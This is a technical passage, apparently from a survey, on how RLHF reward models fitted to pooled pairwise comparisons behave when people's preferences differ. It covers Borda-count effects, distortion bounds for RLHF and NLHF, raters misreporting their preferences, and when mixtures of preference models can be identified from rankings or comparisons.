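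Random errors of judgement often fit this description reasonably well, but differences in taste usually don't. In the mixture that Myers and colleagues use, a person who puts an unusually high weight on the fruit shelf values every fruit-shelf run more than average, so the deviations for those runs are correlated. Deviations also differ in size between runs, because a feature that people disagree about has no effect on runs where it is zero. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance when the data contain several modes. The fitted order may still be right, such as when all the modes agree on it, but there is no general guarantee.

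One might hope that the fit is at least safe when majorities are right. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a counterexample with three items and three groups of people:

| Share of people | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The average utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. Majorities agree with this order on every pair, since A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. But A's Borda count is 0.6 and B's is 0.65, so B gets the highest fitted reward, about 0.15 above A. A system that maximized the fitted reward would therefore pick B, which has less than half of A's average utility and loses to A in a head-to-head vote.

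Xing gets almost the same comparison data from a very different cause. In his example, everyone shares one reward function, which gives A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 0, but people pay much more attention when comparing B with C than in the other two comparisons. At one setting he considers, A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, and B beats C about 88% of the time. The fitted reward function again ranks B first. From these comparisons alone, a developer couldn't tell whether to look for more reward functions or to give the raters more time.

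### Borda count as an average of ranks

The counterexample works because a fitted reward takes little account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues make this precise with an identity,

$$\text{Borda count of } a = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

where $F_z(u(a,z))$ is the share of items that a person in context $z$ values less than $a$, with ties counting half. In words, take each person's own ranking, note how far up it the item stands, and average these positions over people. (Their version also counts each item as tying with itself, which changes the numbers slightly but never the order.)

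With three items, and leaving out each item's tie with itself, a first place counts 1, a second place ½ and a last place 0. In the counterexample, A is first for 60% of people and last for everyone else, so its Borda count is 0.6. B is first for 30% and second for 70%, so its Borda count is 0.65. If A were worth 10,000 to its supporters instead of 10, it would still be first on their lists and its Borda count would still be 0.6.

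Average utility can be written in the same form, with the plain value $u(a,z)$ in place of $F_z(u(a,z))$. The two differ most at extreme values. If the values a person puts on the items roughly follow a bell curve, $F_z$ is S-shaped and flattens out at both ends, so going from very good to superb adds little. This gives less weight to people with an urgent need, like the poorer students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. But it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from outweighing everyone else, an outcome Siththaranjan and colleagues think could be dangerous. Comparisons can't show which rule is better, and no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utility.

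Ranks also explain why C could determine whether A or B came out ahead in the 60–40 example. An item's rank depends on the other items on the list. Each item that someone places between A and B widens the distance between them on that person's list, even if the person hardly cares which of the two they get.

### When one reward can fit pooled comparisons

Fang and colleagues point out that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs but only $n-1$ free rewards. The 351 banana trajectories have 61,425 win rates but only 350 free rewards, so an exact fit requires the win rates to be related in a particular way.

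Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what that relation is. For a fixed prompt, let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a record in the dataset has $a$ as the winner and $b$ as the loser. A Bradley-Terry model fits the win rates exactly if and only if there is a positive function $h$ with

$$\frac{P(a,b)}{P(b,a)} = \frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

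for every pair that the data contain. The reward is then the logarithm of $h$.

They also show that some Bradley-Terry model always fits if, for each prompt, the developer draws the winning answer from one source and the losing answer independently from another. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Conversely, any set of win rates that fits a Bradley-Terry model could have come from such a process. Pukdee and colleagues warn that independence may fail when someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one, since the two are then closely related.

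Xing gives an equivalent test that is easier to do by hand. A single reward can fit the data exactly only if the log-odds of the comparisons add up to zero around every closed loop of items. In the counterexample, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C. A single reward that matched both would give odds of 13.5 to 1 for A over C, or a 93% chance, but the observed share is 60%.

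Majority preferences in mixed data can even form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank the items A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Every item has a Borda count of 0.5, so the fitted rewards are all equal, and the model predicts an even split for each pair when the true split is two to one. Dong and colleagues use win rates like these to show that even perfectly informative features don't help.

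When no reward function fits the data exactly, Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted reward is the one whose predicted win rates have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed ones. This is a standard measure of how much worse one set of probabilities predicts outcomes than the true set. Pairs count in proportion to how often people compare them. In a simulation, they fitted rewards to two datasets, one that a Bradley-Terry model could represent and one that it couldn't, designed so that both should lead to the same reward. More data brought both fits closer to that reward, and with 131,072 comparisons they came close to it. But a single reward still described the second dataset poorly, with predicted win rates off by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 for the first.

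A single reward function can fit data from several well, so a good fit is limited evidence that there is only one. The two opposed groups of robot users produce an even split on every pair, which a reward of zero for every option fits perfectly. Less extreme mixtures can also be hard to detect. In the earlier mixture of a 60% mode with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and a 40% mode with the reverse, A beats B about 55% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single reward function that matched those two results would predict that A beats C 59% of the time, while the true figure is 58%. Detecting that difference would take several thousand comparisons.

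A bad fit isn't proof of several groups either, as Xing's inattentive raters show. Xing also tested about 15,000 decisive votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The loops were further from zero than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single score per model fits the votes exactly. The evidence weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. The misfit was also small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and part of that was sampling noise. A single score therefore predicts these votes almost as well as any model could. But a reward of zero would also predict the opposed robot users' pooled comparisons as well as any model could, even though it would be wrong about every user.

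## When the single reward misstates what people want

The argument against fitting one reward function to everybody is that people want different things, and the fitted reward depends on how often an item wins, regardless of how much is at stake for the people choosing. A system trained to score well on that reward can therefore choose an option that leaves people worse off, on average, than another it could have chosen.

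In the Pell Grant chatbot example, including a paragraph about the grant has the higher average utility because it helps the poorer students far more than it bothers the well-off majority. But the majority prefers the answer without it, so the fitted reward ranks it lower. If the company instead asked for numerical ratings and fitted them by least squares, the fitted reward would be each answer's average rating, and the answer with the paragraph would score higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of regression always recovers average utility if the ratings are utilities, a condition that would fail if people used the rating scale differently from one another.

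The example is invented, and it only works if the student's income is hidden from the reward model. A chatbot's reward model receives the whole conversation, so it can learn that students who mention money worries like to hear about grants. The harm then falls on students who don't mention such worries.

### A useful option that loses most comparisons

Suppose that including the paragraph costs 80% of users 0.1 each and gives the other 20% a gain of 0.9. Average utility rises by 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.10. Suppose also that each person answers according to a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, so that someone whose utility changes by $d$ votes for the paragraph with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$. Here $\beta$ is the steepness, which sets how reliably people pick what they value more. With $\beta = 10$, the paragraph's share of the votes is

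$$0.8\,\sigma(-1) + 0.2\,\sigma(9) \approx 0.215 + 0.200 = 0.415$$

Including the paragraph helps people on average, but it loses about 58% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.34 lower than the reward for leaving the paragraph out.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens. People who gain 0.9 from the paragraph already vote for it almost every time, so gaining 9 would barely change their votes. People who lose only 0.1 still vote against it 73% of the time. A stake nine times as large therefore moves a person's chance of voting for or against the paragraph only about twice as far from 50%, which isn't enough to outweigh four times as many people on the other side.

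The fit does reflect stakes to some extent, though. With $\beta = 1$, the same paragraph wins 52% of comparisons, and it keeps its majority until $\beta$ reaches about 5. When people answer noisily, the curve is nearly straight over the range of their stakes, so adding up votes is almost the same as adding up utilities. People who hardly care answer almost at random, and their answers become more consistent the more they care. More reliable raters would therefore make the fitted reward a worse guide to average utility. If nobody ever made a mistake, votes would no longer reflect how much people care, and the paragraph would win only 20% of the time.

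How much the gap of 0.34 changes the chatbot's behavior again depends on the training penalty for changing the model. A chatbot that includes the paragraph half the time before training might include it 42% of the time afterward, or only 3% if the penalty is ten times weaker.

### What single comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that no method that uses only anonymous single comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited data. Their proof uses two options, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value $b$ at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Everyone picks the option they value more, so $b$ wins exactly half its comparisons in both populations. A method that always gives the same output for the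 same data must rank the options identically in both cases, so it gets at least one wrong.

The people in this proof never make mistakes, so their rankings lack the information about stakes that mistakes carry. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the method still fails with realistic noise, even when everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model and the steepness is known.

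In a numerical example of their construction, $\beta$ is 4.6 and there are 100 options, one of them special. About 18.7% of people value the special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When the special option is compared with another, its few supporters raise its chance of winning by exactly as much as its many mild opponents lower it. Each person values the other options equally, so either option is equally likely to win in every comparison, and the data contain no clue about which option is special. The special option has an average utility of 0.187, and each of the others has 0.081. Any method has to guess, and it will nearly always choose an option with less than half the special option's average utility.

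Aiyer and Shao (2026) give the general reason in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*. Asking more people improves the estimate of the average of $\sigma(\beta d)$, but the ranking should depend on the average of $d$. Because $\sigma$ is curved, the two averages can favour different options. Asking each person the same question several times avoids this problem, but real datasets have few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao report that Chatbot Arena's dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

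### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, a term from voting theory. It is the average utility of the best available policy divided by that of the method's policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. A policy here assigns a probability to each answer to one prompt. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

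Their analysis assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that the raters are a random sample of the users, and that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$. The bounds apply as the number of comparisons grows without limit. They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which doesn't fit a reward. NLHF looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote on average. In the earlier 60–40 example, where the fitted reward puts B first, NLHF picks A, which wins both of its contests.

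To turn these bounds into numbers, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, which makes $\beta$ about 4.6. The bounds are then as follows:

| Method | Free to choose any answer | Limited to staying near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
| NLHF | 2.34 | 2.34 |
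| RLHF and DPO | above 2.34, at most about 5.5 | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

The first row applies when there are many options. As $\beta$ grows, the best possible bound approaches $\beta/2$, while unrestricted RLHF, which can choose any answer, has a distortion between about $\beta$ and about $\beta^2/4$. When raters are noisy, NLHF and unrestricted RLHF have similar bounds. At $\beta = 1$, they are 1.08 and 1.17 respectively.

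The proof for NLHF replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. If $x$ and $y$ are two answers with average utilities $\bar u(x)$ and $\bar u(y)$, then

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,\bar u(x) - \ell_\beta\,\bar u(y)\big), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell_\beta = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

$L$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, and $\ell_\beta$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. NLHF's mix wins at least half the time against every permitted mix, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when $x$ is NLHF's mix and $y$ is the best mix, so the best mix has at most $L/\ell_\beta$ times the average utility of NLHF's. That ratio is 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6. The proof for RLHF uses the inequality twice, comparing the Borda winner once with the best option and once with its typical opponents,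 so its upper bound is the square of $L/\ell_\beta$.

The exponential result needs a more unusual situation. In one example, there are three answers and $\beta = 10$. Out of every 1,000 people, 999 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person values B at 1 and the others at 0. A's average utility is about 0.1 and B's is 0.001. Against C, however, A wins about 6 comparisons in 10,000 and B about 10, because the one person who values B picks it nearly every time. If C appears in comparisons 10,000 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C almost entirely determine the fitted rewards. With C's reward set to 0, A gets about −7.3 and B about −6.9. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and produces C so rarely that the limit on change effectively rules C out, RLHF moves to B, whose average utility is about a hundredth of A's.

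This depends on raters constantly judging an answer that the starting model almost never gives. Developers often draw the answers for comparison from the model they are training, which makes this mismatch much smaller. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same. They prove that if developers choose the two items in a pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit for a given $\beta$. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

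Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the 80% value leaving the paragraph out at 0.1 and including it at 0, while the 20% value these options at 0 and 0.9. The averages are 0.08 and 0.18, so leaving it out has a distortion of 2.25. Now suppose the 80% value the two options at 1 and 0.9, and the 20% value them at 0.1 and 1. Each person's gap between the options is unchanged, so they give the same answers. Leaving the paragraph out still loses people 0.10 on average, but the distortion is only 1.12. NLHF makes no difference to this example either, because with two options and no limit on change it picks whichever wins more often.

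### Reasons to give false answers

Because a fitted reward follows the Borda count, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the 60–40 example, the 60% who rank A, B, C want A to come first, but the Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. These raters already vote for A over B, so changing that answer wouldn't help them, but they can claim to prefer C to B. If all of them do, B's count falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins. Just over a third of them would be enough.

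The other group can respond by misreporting its preferences too. Its members actually rank the items B, C, A, so a win for A is their worst outcome. If they pretend that C is their favourite, C beats B in every comparison and gets a Borda count of 0.7, ahead of A's 0.6. The fitted reward then ranks C first, although everyone prefers B to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count's vulnerability to manipulation is well known in voting theory, and that RLHF inherits it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed remedy called the Median-of-MLEs, which is only approximately proof against manipulation. The paper's leading example of a fully manipulation-proof rule is random dictatorship, where the system picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's ranking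 matters only if it is the one chosen. However, a widely disliked option wins whenever the system picks one of its few supporters.

How much this matters depends on who gives the feedback. To benefit from lying, raters have to know roughly what others will say and what the developer will do with the answers, and enough of them have to lie. With 40 contractors who each judge an equal share of the comparisons, more than eight would have to lie in the same direction to change the winner in the 60–40 example, and contractors usually have little stake in the outcome. A company that sells a model, or a political group that wants a chatbot to favour its views, has more reason to organise votes on a public site.

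### In defence of a single reward

Average utility is itself a disputable standard. If 999 people each lose 0.5 from an answer and one person gains 1,000, maximizing average utility means giving that answer. Gölz and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that nobody's utility exceeds 1, but they are deciding how much each person may count, and no comparison data could confirm that decision. Using the same $\beta$ for everyone is a similar decision. It treats people who answer consistently as caring a lot, when they may only be careful.

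Borda count favours widely acceptable options, and it never picks an option that loses to every other option head to head. Such an option gets less than half the votes in each comparison, so its Borda count is below ½. The average over all options is exactly ½, so some other option must score higher.

The tendency to compromise has limits. Suppose half the people rank three items B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. A is the natural compromise, since nobody puts it last. But every pair splits evenly, so every item has a Borda count of ½ and the fitted rewards are equal. If the halves instead ranked the items A, B, C and C, B, A, the compromise would be B, but the comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues use pairs of electorates like these to prove that, among rules that give points for each rank, only Borda count can be determined from pooled comparisons. A developer who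 wanted to add points for first places or subtract them for last places would need more detailed data.

The worst cases may also be rare. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond directly to the exponential bound in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, and Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning the developer confines rewards to a fixed range, and their subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The three-answer example suggests how clipping can help. If no reward may be more than 5 below C's, A and B both get −5, so RLHF no longer favours B over A and the model still gives A half the time. It then reaches about half of the best available average utility, compared with a hundredth without clipping.

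Losses are small when most people like the same thing. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove this for policies that, like NLHF's, no fixed alternative beats on average. If $\bar u^\star$ is the average utility of the best shared policy, and $\Delta$ is how much more people would get on average if each received their own favourite, then with enough data

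$$\bar u(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar u^\star - \Big(\frac{L}{\ell_\beta} - 1\Big)\Delta$$

Suppose people would get 0.75 on average from the best shared answer and 0.80 from their own favourites. With $\beta = 4.6$, the policy is guaranteed to reach at least 0.68, whereas the general bound of 2.34 would guarantee only 0.32. The formula doesn't cover a fitted reward, which can rank first an option that a majority would vote against.

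Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one error-free comparison per person, and calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Although the worst-case bound is infinite for error-free answers, NLHF's distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

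NLHF raised the average rating over the whole population compared with serving the four coffees at random, but it lowered the average for several groups. Random serving had a worst-group distortion of only 1.12. A policy with a modest overall loss can therefore leave some groups worse off than no training would. The study didn't test RLHF, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among answers to a prompt.

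Pooled training did better in the same paper's second experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages, educations and tastes. NLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.36, compared with 1.74 for random serving, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and hardly any persona rated them highest. The ratings are synthetic, so they are weak evidence of how much real people disagree. They do illustrate why a single reward can be useful despite disagreement, since much of what a chatbot learns from it, such as getting facts right, is something nearly everyone wants.

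*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that RLHF helps when the goal is stable and the reward matches it, because training makes acceptable answers more common. When users weigh several goals differently, training on one fixed weighting concentrates the model on answers that suit that weighting and leaves fewer good ones for everyone else. The paper proposes keeping a wider range of answers and choosing among them once the user's goal is known.

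## What data can reveal the separate reward functions

Suppose half the people rank three items A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50. The same happens in a population where all six orders are equally common, so a developer who collects only anonymous comparisons can't tell the two populations apart, however many people answer. Full rankings distinguish them easily, because nobody in the divided population ranks B first, while a third of the people in the other population do.

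Comparisons do reveal one thing about B's place in the rankings:

$$P(B \text{ first}) - P(B \text{ last}) = p(B,A) + p(B,C) - 1$$

The right side is zero in both populations, so B comes first exactly as often as it comes last, but that could be never or a third of the time. The probabilities of the six orders must add up to 1, so five of them are free, and three win rates can't determine five numbers.

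The difference remains when people make mistakes. If the two equal and opposite groups of robot users also see a medium-speed run, halfway between the fastest and the slowest, their choices between any two runs still split evenly. But when they rank all three, the medium run comes first only 17.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if nobody cared about speed.

A ranking reveals more than separate comparisons because a single reward function produces the whole ranking. Anonymous comparisons show how often A beats B and how often B beats C, but not whether the people who chose A over B also chose B over C.

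### Strict and generic identifiability

A mixture's parameters are its mixing coefficients and each mode's rewards. The mixture is identifiable from some kind of data if any two different sets of parameters give at least one possible answer different probabilities. Two sets don't count as different if they differ only in how the modes are named or by a constant added to all of one mode's rewards. In its strict form, the condition has to hold for every possible set of parameters.

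Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, give a recipe for building mixtures that break this condition. For two modes and three items, it yields the following pair:

| | Share of responses | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1, mode 1 | 70% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Mixture 1, mode 2 | 30% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Mixture 2, mode 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
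| Mixture 2, mode 2 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Under both mixtures, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%, and B and C are interchangeable. Each of the six possible orders therefore has the same probability under mixture 1 as under mixture 2. But in mixture 1 both modes give A the highest reward, while in mixture 2 a fifth of the responses come from a mode that gives A the lowest. Even with unlimited full rankings, a developer couldn't tell whether that minority exists.

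The example is artificial, since every mode values B and C exactly equally. If the rewards were picked at random from a continuous range, an exact tie would have probability zero. Generic identifiability allows for such exceptions, as long as the parameters that can't be identified form a set of measure zero.

### How many modes a full ranking can reveal

Zhao and colleagues prove three results about $M$ Plackett-Luce modes when people rank all $n$ items:

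- If $M \ge (n+1)/2$, the mixture is not strictly identifiable.
- If $M = 2$ and $n \ge 4$, it is strictly identifiable.
- If $n \ge 6$ and $M \le \lfloor (n-2)/2 \rfloor!$, it is generically identifiable.

The negative result uses the same trick as the table. If all items but one are tied, only the position of the remaining item in a ranking is informative. Each mode is then described by a list of $n$ probabilities, one for each position, and any $n+1$ such lists satisfy a linear equation. When $n + 1 = 2M$, Zhao and colleagues show that half the coefficients are positive and half are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures of $M$ modes that produce every ranking with the same probability.

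For two modes and four items, they prove that no such equation exists. In one typical case, the equation would require a cubic polynomial to have four distinct zeros, which is impossible. They conjecture that the limit of $(n+1)/2$ is exact for larger numbers of modes too.

The generic bound grows much faster:

| Items ranked | Generically identifiable up to | Not strictly identifiable from |
|---|---|---|
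| 6 | 2 modes | 4 modes |
| 7 | 2 modes | 4 modes |
| 8 | 6 modes | 5 modes |
| 9 | 6 modes | 5 modes |
| 10 | 24 modes | 6 modes |

With six or seven items, the generic bound adds nothing because it covers at most two modes, which are already strictly identifiable. Three modes over six items may well be identifiable, but none of the three theorems covers that case.

The proof of the generic bound shows how correlations between parts of a ranking can reveal the separate reward functions. It splits six items into the pairs A and B, C and D, and E and F. Within a single mode, a person's order for one pair is independent of their order for the others. So if people who rank A above B also tend to rank C above D, the correlation must come from differences between the modes. The three orders have eight possible combinations, so the developer observes seven free probabilities. There are also seven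 unknowns, because each of the two modes has three win probabilities and there is one mixing coefficient. A known theorem about three-way probability tables then guarantees a unique solution outside a set of measure zero. With ten items, the groups have four, four and two items. Four items have 24 possible orders, which is why the bound rises to 24 modes.

Zhao and colleagues use their results to question an earlier analysis of an Irish election. Gormley and Murphy had fitted four Plackett-Luce modes to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the modes as voting blocs. Four modes over five items are not strictly identifiable, and the theorem on generic identifiability requires at least six items, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. Nobody has shown that one does, but Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone interpreting the blocs should first give some reason to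 think they are unique.

### Rankings of a few items from a long list

Ranking all 351 banana trajectories is impractical, so Myers and colleagues ask people to rank $K$ at a time. They state that $M$ modes are generically identifiable from such queries if $M \le \lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$, which is the bound above with $K$ in place of $n$.

Their proof assumes that two different sets of parameters give the same answers to every query. The sets must differ in a mixing coefficient or in some mode's reward gap between two trajectories. Any query that includes those two trajectories is a full ranking of $K$ items, so the theorem of Zhao and colleagues seems to guarantee that its answers reveal the difference, contradicting the assumption.

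The proof concludes that every mixture within the bound is identifiable, but the theorem it relies on allows exceptions. When $K = 8$, the bound permits six modes, yet some mixtures of only five cannot be identified. The proof also doesn't match the modes across queries. If two modes are equally common, each query may reveal two sets of rewards without showing which set from one query belongs with which set from another.

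The theorem also may not cover the robot's rewards. It lets every trajectory have its own reward, but the robot's rewards are all computed from features using 13 weights per mode. The reward functions that 13 weights can produce are themselves a set of measure zero among all reward functions on 351 trajectories, so in principle they could all be exceptions to the theorem.

For two modes, the result still holds without exceptions. Suppose the modes disagree about the reward gap between trajectories X and Y. A query with X, Y and at least two other trajectories reveals both modes' rewards for everything in it, because two modes over four items are strictly identifiable. The developer can repeat this with different other trajectories, use the gap between X and Y to tell which mode is which in each query, and so recover both reward functions in full.

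This argument requires only $K \ge 4$, whereas the factorial bound requires six items for two modes. Myers and colleagues used six items in their experiments, including a simulation with five modes, which is outside their bound.

The weights may not be identifiable even when the rewards are. Every banana trajectory ends on exactly one shelf, so adding the same number to all three shelf weights raises every reward equally and doesn't change any answer. The rankings can therefore reveal only the differences between the shelf weights.

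### Shorter answers

People can also give less than a full ranking of a set. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study what happens when people give only their top few choices from the whole list, rank a small subset, or pick one favourite from a small set. For two modes, the results are:

| What people provide | Strictly identifies two modes? |
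|---|---|
| The order of two items | No |
| The order of three items | No |
| Their top two from the whole list | No |
| Their top two, plus comparisons | Yes |
| Their top three from the whole list | Yes |
| The order of four items | Yes |
| Their favourite from sets of two, three and four | Yes |

The negative results show that the data can't always identify $M$ modes if the length of the top list plus the number of items in each small ranking is at most $2M - 1$. If there are no small rankings, the second number is set to 1. For two modes the limit is 3, so a top-two list alone, with a total of 3, is not always enough. Adding comparisons raises the total to 4, which is above the limit.

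Favourites are perhaps the most useful kind of data in practice, since each answer takes one click, but the developer needs them from sets of all three sizes.

InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four answers at a time, which, according to the table, is enough to identify two modes over a fixed set of answers. But if developers store only the pairs, without recording which ones came from the same ranking, they lose the link between a person's choices.

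### Whether comparisons could be enough

Comparisons should be held to the same standard as rankings. Myers and colleagues argue that methods based on comparisons can't be extended to several reward functions, because "failure cases can be constructed". Such cases do exist, including the equal and opposite robot users, but they also exist for rankings when there are enough modes, and Myers and colleagues accept a generic guarantee for rankings.

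Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry modes over five or more items is generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons alone, even if each comparison comes from a different person whose mode is unknown.

At least five items are needed to recover two modes from win rates, because with fewer items there are more unknowns than equations. Two modes over $n$ items have $2(n-1)$ free rewards and one mixing coefficient, or $2n - 1$ unknowns. The data supply one win rate per pair of items, or $n(n-1)/2$ in total. Four items give six win rates for seven unknowns, and five items give ten for nine.

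Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations. They proved that if one sufficiently well-behaved example has a unique solution, then almost all cases do, and they used algebra software to check such an example. With the same method, they showed that best-of-three choices are enough to identify two modes over four or more items in almost all cases.

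This works because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Two modes usually produce small inconsistencies between win rates that no single reward function can reproduce, although the equal and opposite groups produce none. The sizes of these inconsistencies reveal the modes.

The approach therefore depends heavily on each mode following the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If people's errors follow a slightly different curve, one reward function can produce similar inconsistencies, and a developer might mistake them for signs of a second mode. Rankings are less exposed to this problem because the argument that splits six items into three pairs requires people's errors on different items to be independent, but not to follow a particular curve.

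The result covers only two modes. In their September 2026 survey, Fang and colleagues still describe mixtures of Bradley-Terry models as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Best-of-three choices and correlated tastes

Tastes don't always divide into a few modes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume instead that the items' utilities follow one joint normal distribution, with a mean for each item and a correlation for each pair of items.

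Comparisons can't identify this model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for any means and correlations over three or more items, infinitely many others give the same win rates. Even after removing shifts and changes of scale, the model for $n$ items has $n - 2$ more unknowns than there are pairs. So whether comparisons are enough depends on what the developer is willing to assume about how people differ.

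Choices among three options can reveal correlations between utilities that choices between two don't. Suppose commuters choose between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, whose utilities have the same average and vary equally from person to person. Commuters then split evenly between any two options, whatever the correlations. If the three utilities are independent, a third of commuters like each option best. If the utilities of the two buses have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the car's, about 45% of commuters like the car best.

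Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from three items identify all the means and correlations, apart from shift and scale. Their proof combines them with ordinary comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three})$$

This holds because someone who prefers B to C either likes B best of the three or prefers A to B. The developer can therefore calculate the probability of every order of three items without asking anyone to rank them.

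The rest of the proof is geometric. Only differences in utility affect choices, so each person's tastes for three items can be drawn as a point on a plane. Three lines through one point, one for each pair of items, divide the plane into six slices, and each slice corresponds to one order. The win rates give the distance from the centre of the population to each line. Once the distribution is rescaled to be round, the probabilities of the orders determine the angles between the lines, and these angles give the correlations. For more than three items, overlapping sets of three put all the estimates on one scale.

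This model doesn't produce separate reward functions. Two opposed groups would appear in it as negative correlations between the items they disagree about, but it wouldn't show that there are two groups. It can still help predict what a person wants from their other choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also tested this on real data.

### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question is another way to link answers. If the robot users with opposed preferences compare the fastest run with the slowest twice, 91% give the same answer both times. If everyone were indifferent, only half would. Two answers per person are enough to show that the even split comes from strong, opposed preferences.

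Ranking the options by average utility is harder, and the Pell Grant example showed that single votes can produce the wrong ranking. Aiyer and Shao study how many times each person has to compare the same pair. They assume that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with a known steepness $\beta$ and that repeated answers are independent. Their method estimates average utilities and doesn't identify modes.

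They prove that the number of repetitions needed grows with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two options' average utilities, and that no method can achieve slower growth. If the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithm only doubles. A more obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, limit it to the range from −1 to 1, and average the results. This needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repetitions, so the same change in the gap would multiply that number by 100. Limiting the range biases the average. For someone whose true difference is 1, errors can only lower the estimate, and adding more people doesn't remove this bias.

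One of their better methods removes the limit. If an item wins $w$ of a person's $d$ comparisons, it estimates that person's utility difference as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_w - H_{d-w}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}, \quad H_0 = 0$$

On average, this equals the first $d$ terms of an infinite series for the true difference, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. With $d = 1$, the formula gives $1/\beta$ for a win and $-1/\beta$ for a loss, which amounts to counting votes. With $d = 2$, the average is still proportional to the item's share of the votes, so asking everyone twice doesn't change this method's ranking.

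The logarithm omits a constant that depends on $\beta$ and can be large. In the Pell Grant example with $\beta = 10$, the harmonic formula gives the paragraph about the grant a positive average only when each person answers the same question at least 31 times. The people who gain from that paragraph choose it 99.99% of the time, and a few answers are not enough to distinguish that rate from 95%.

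Few people would answer a question 31 times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers, so the answers wouldn't be independent. Aiyer and Shao also propose a method that stops repeating the question at random and gives extra weight to later answers if it continues. The average number of repetitions stays constant as the gap shrinks, but some people still have to answer many times. Even with repetition, the method needs a large sample of people. With the harmonic formula, the number of user and task combinations that Aiyer and Shao prove sufficient grows with $1/\Delta^2$.

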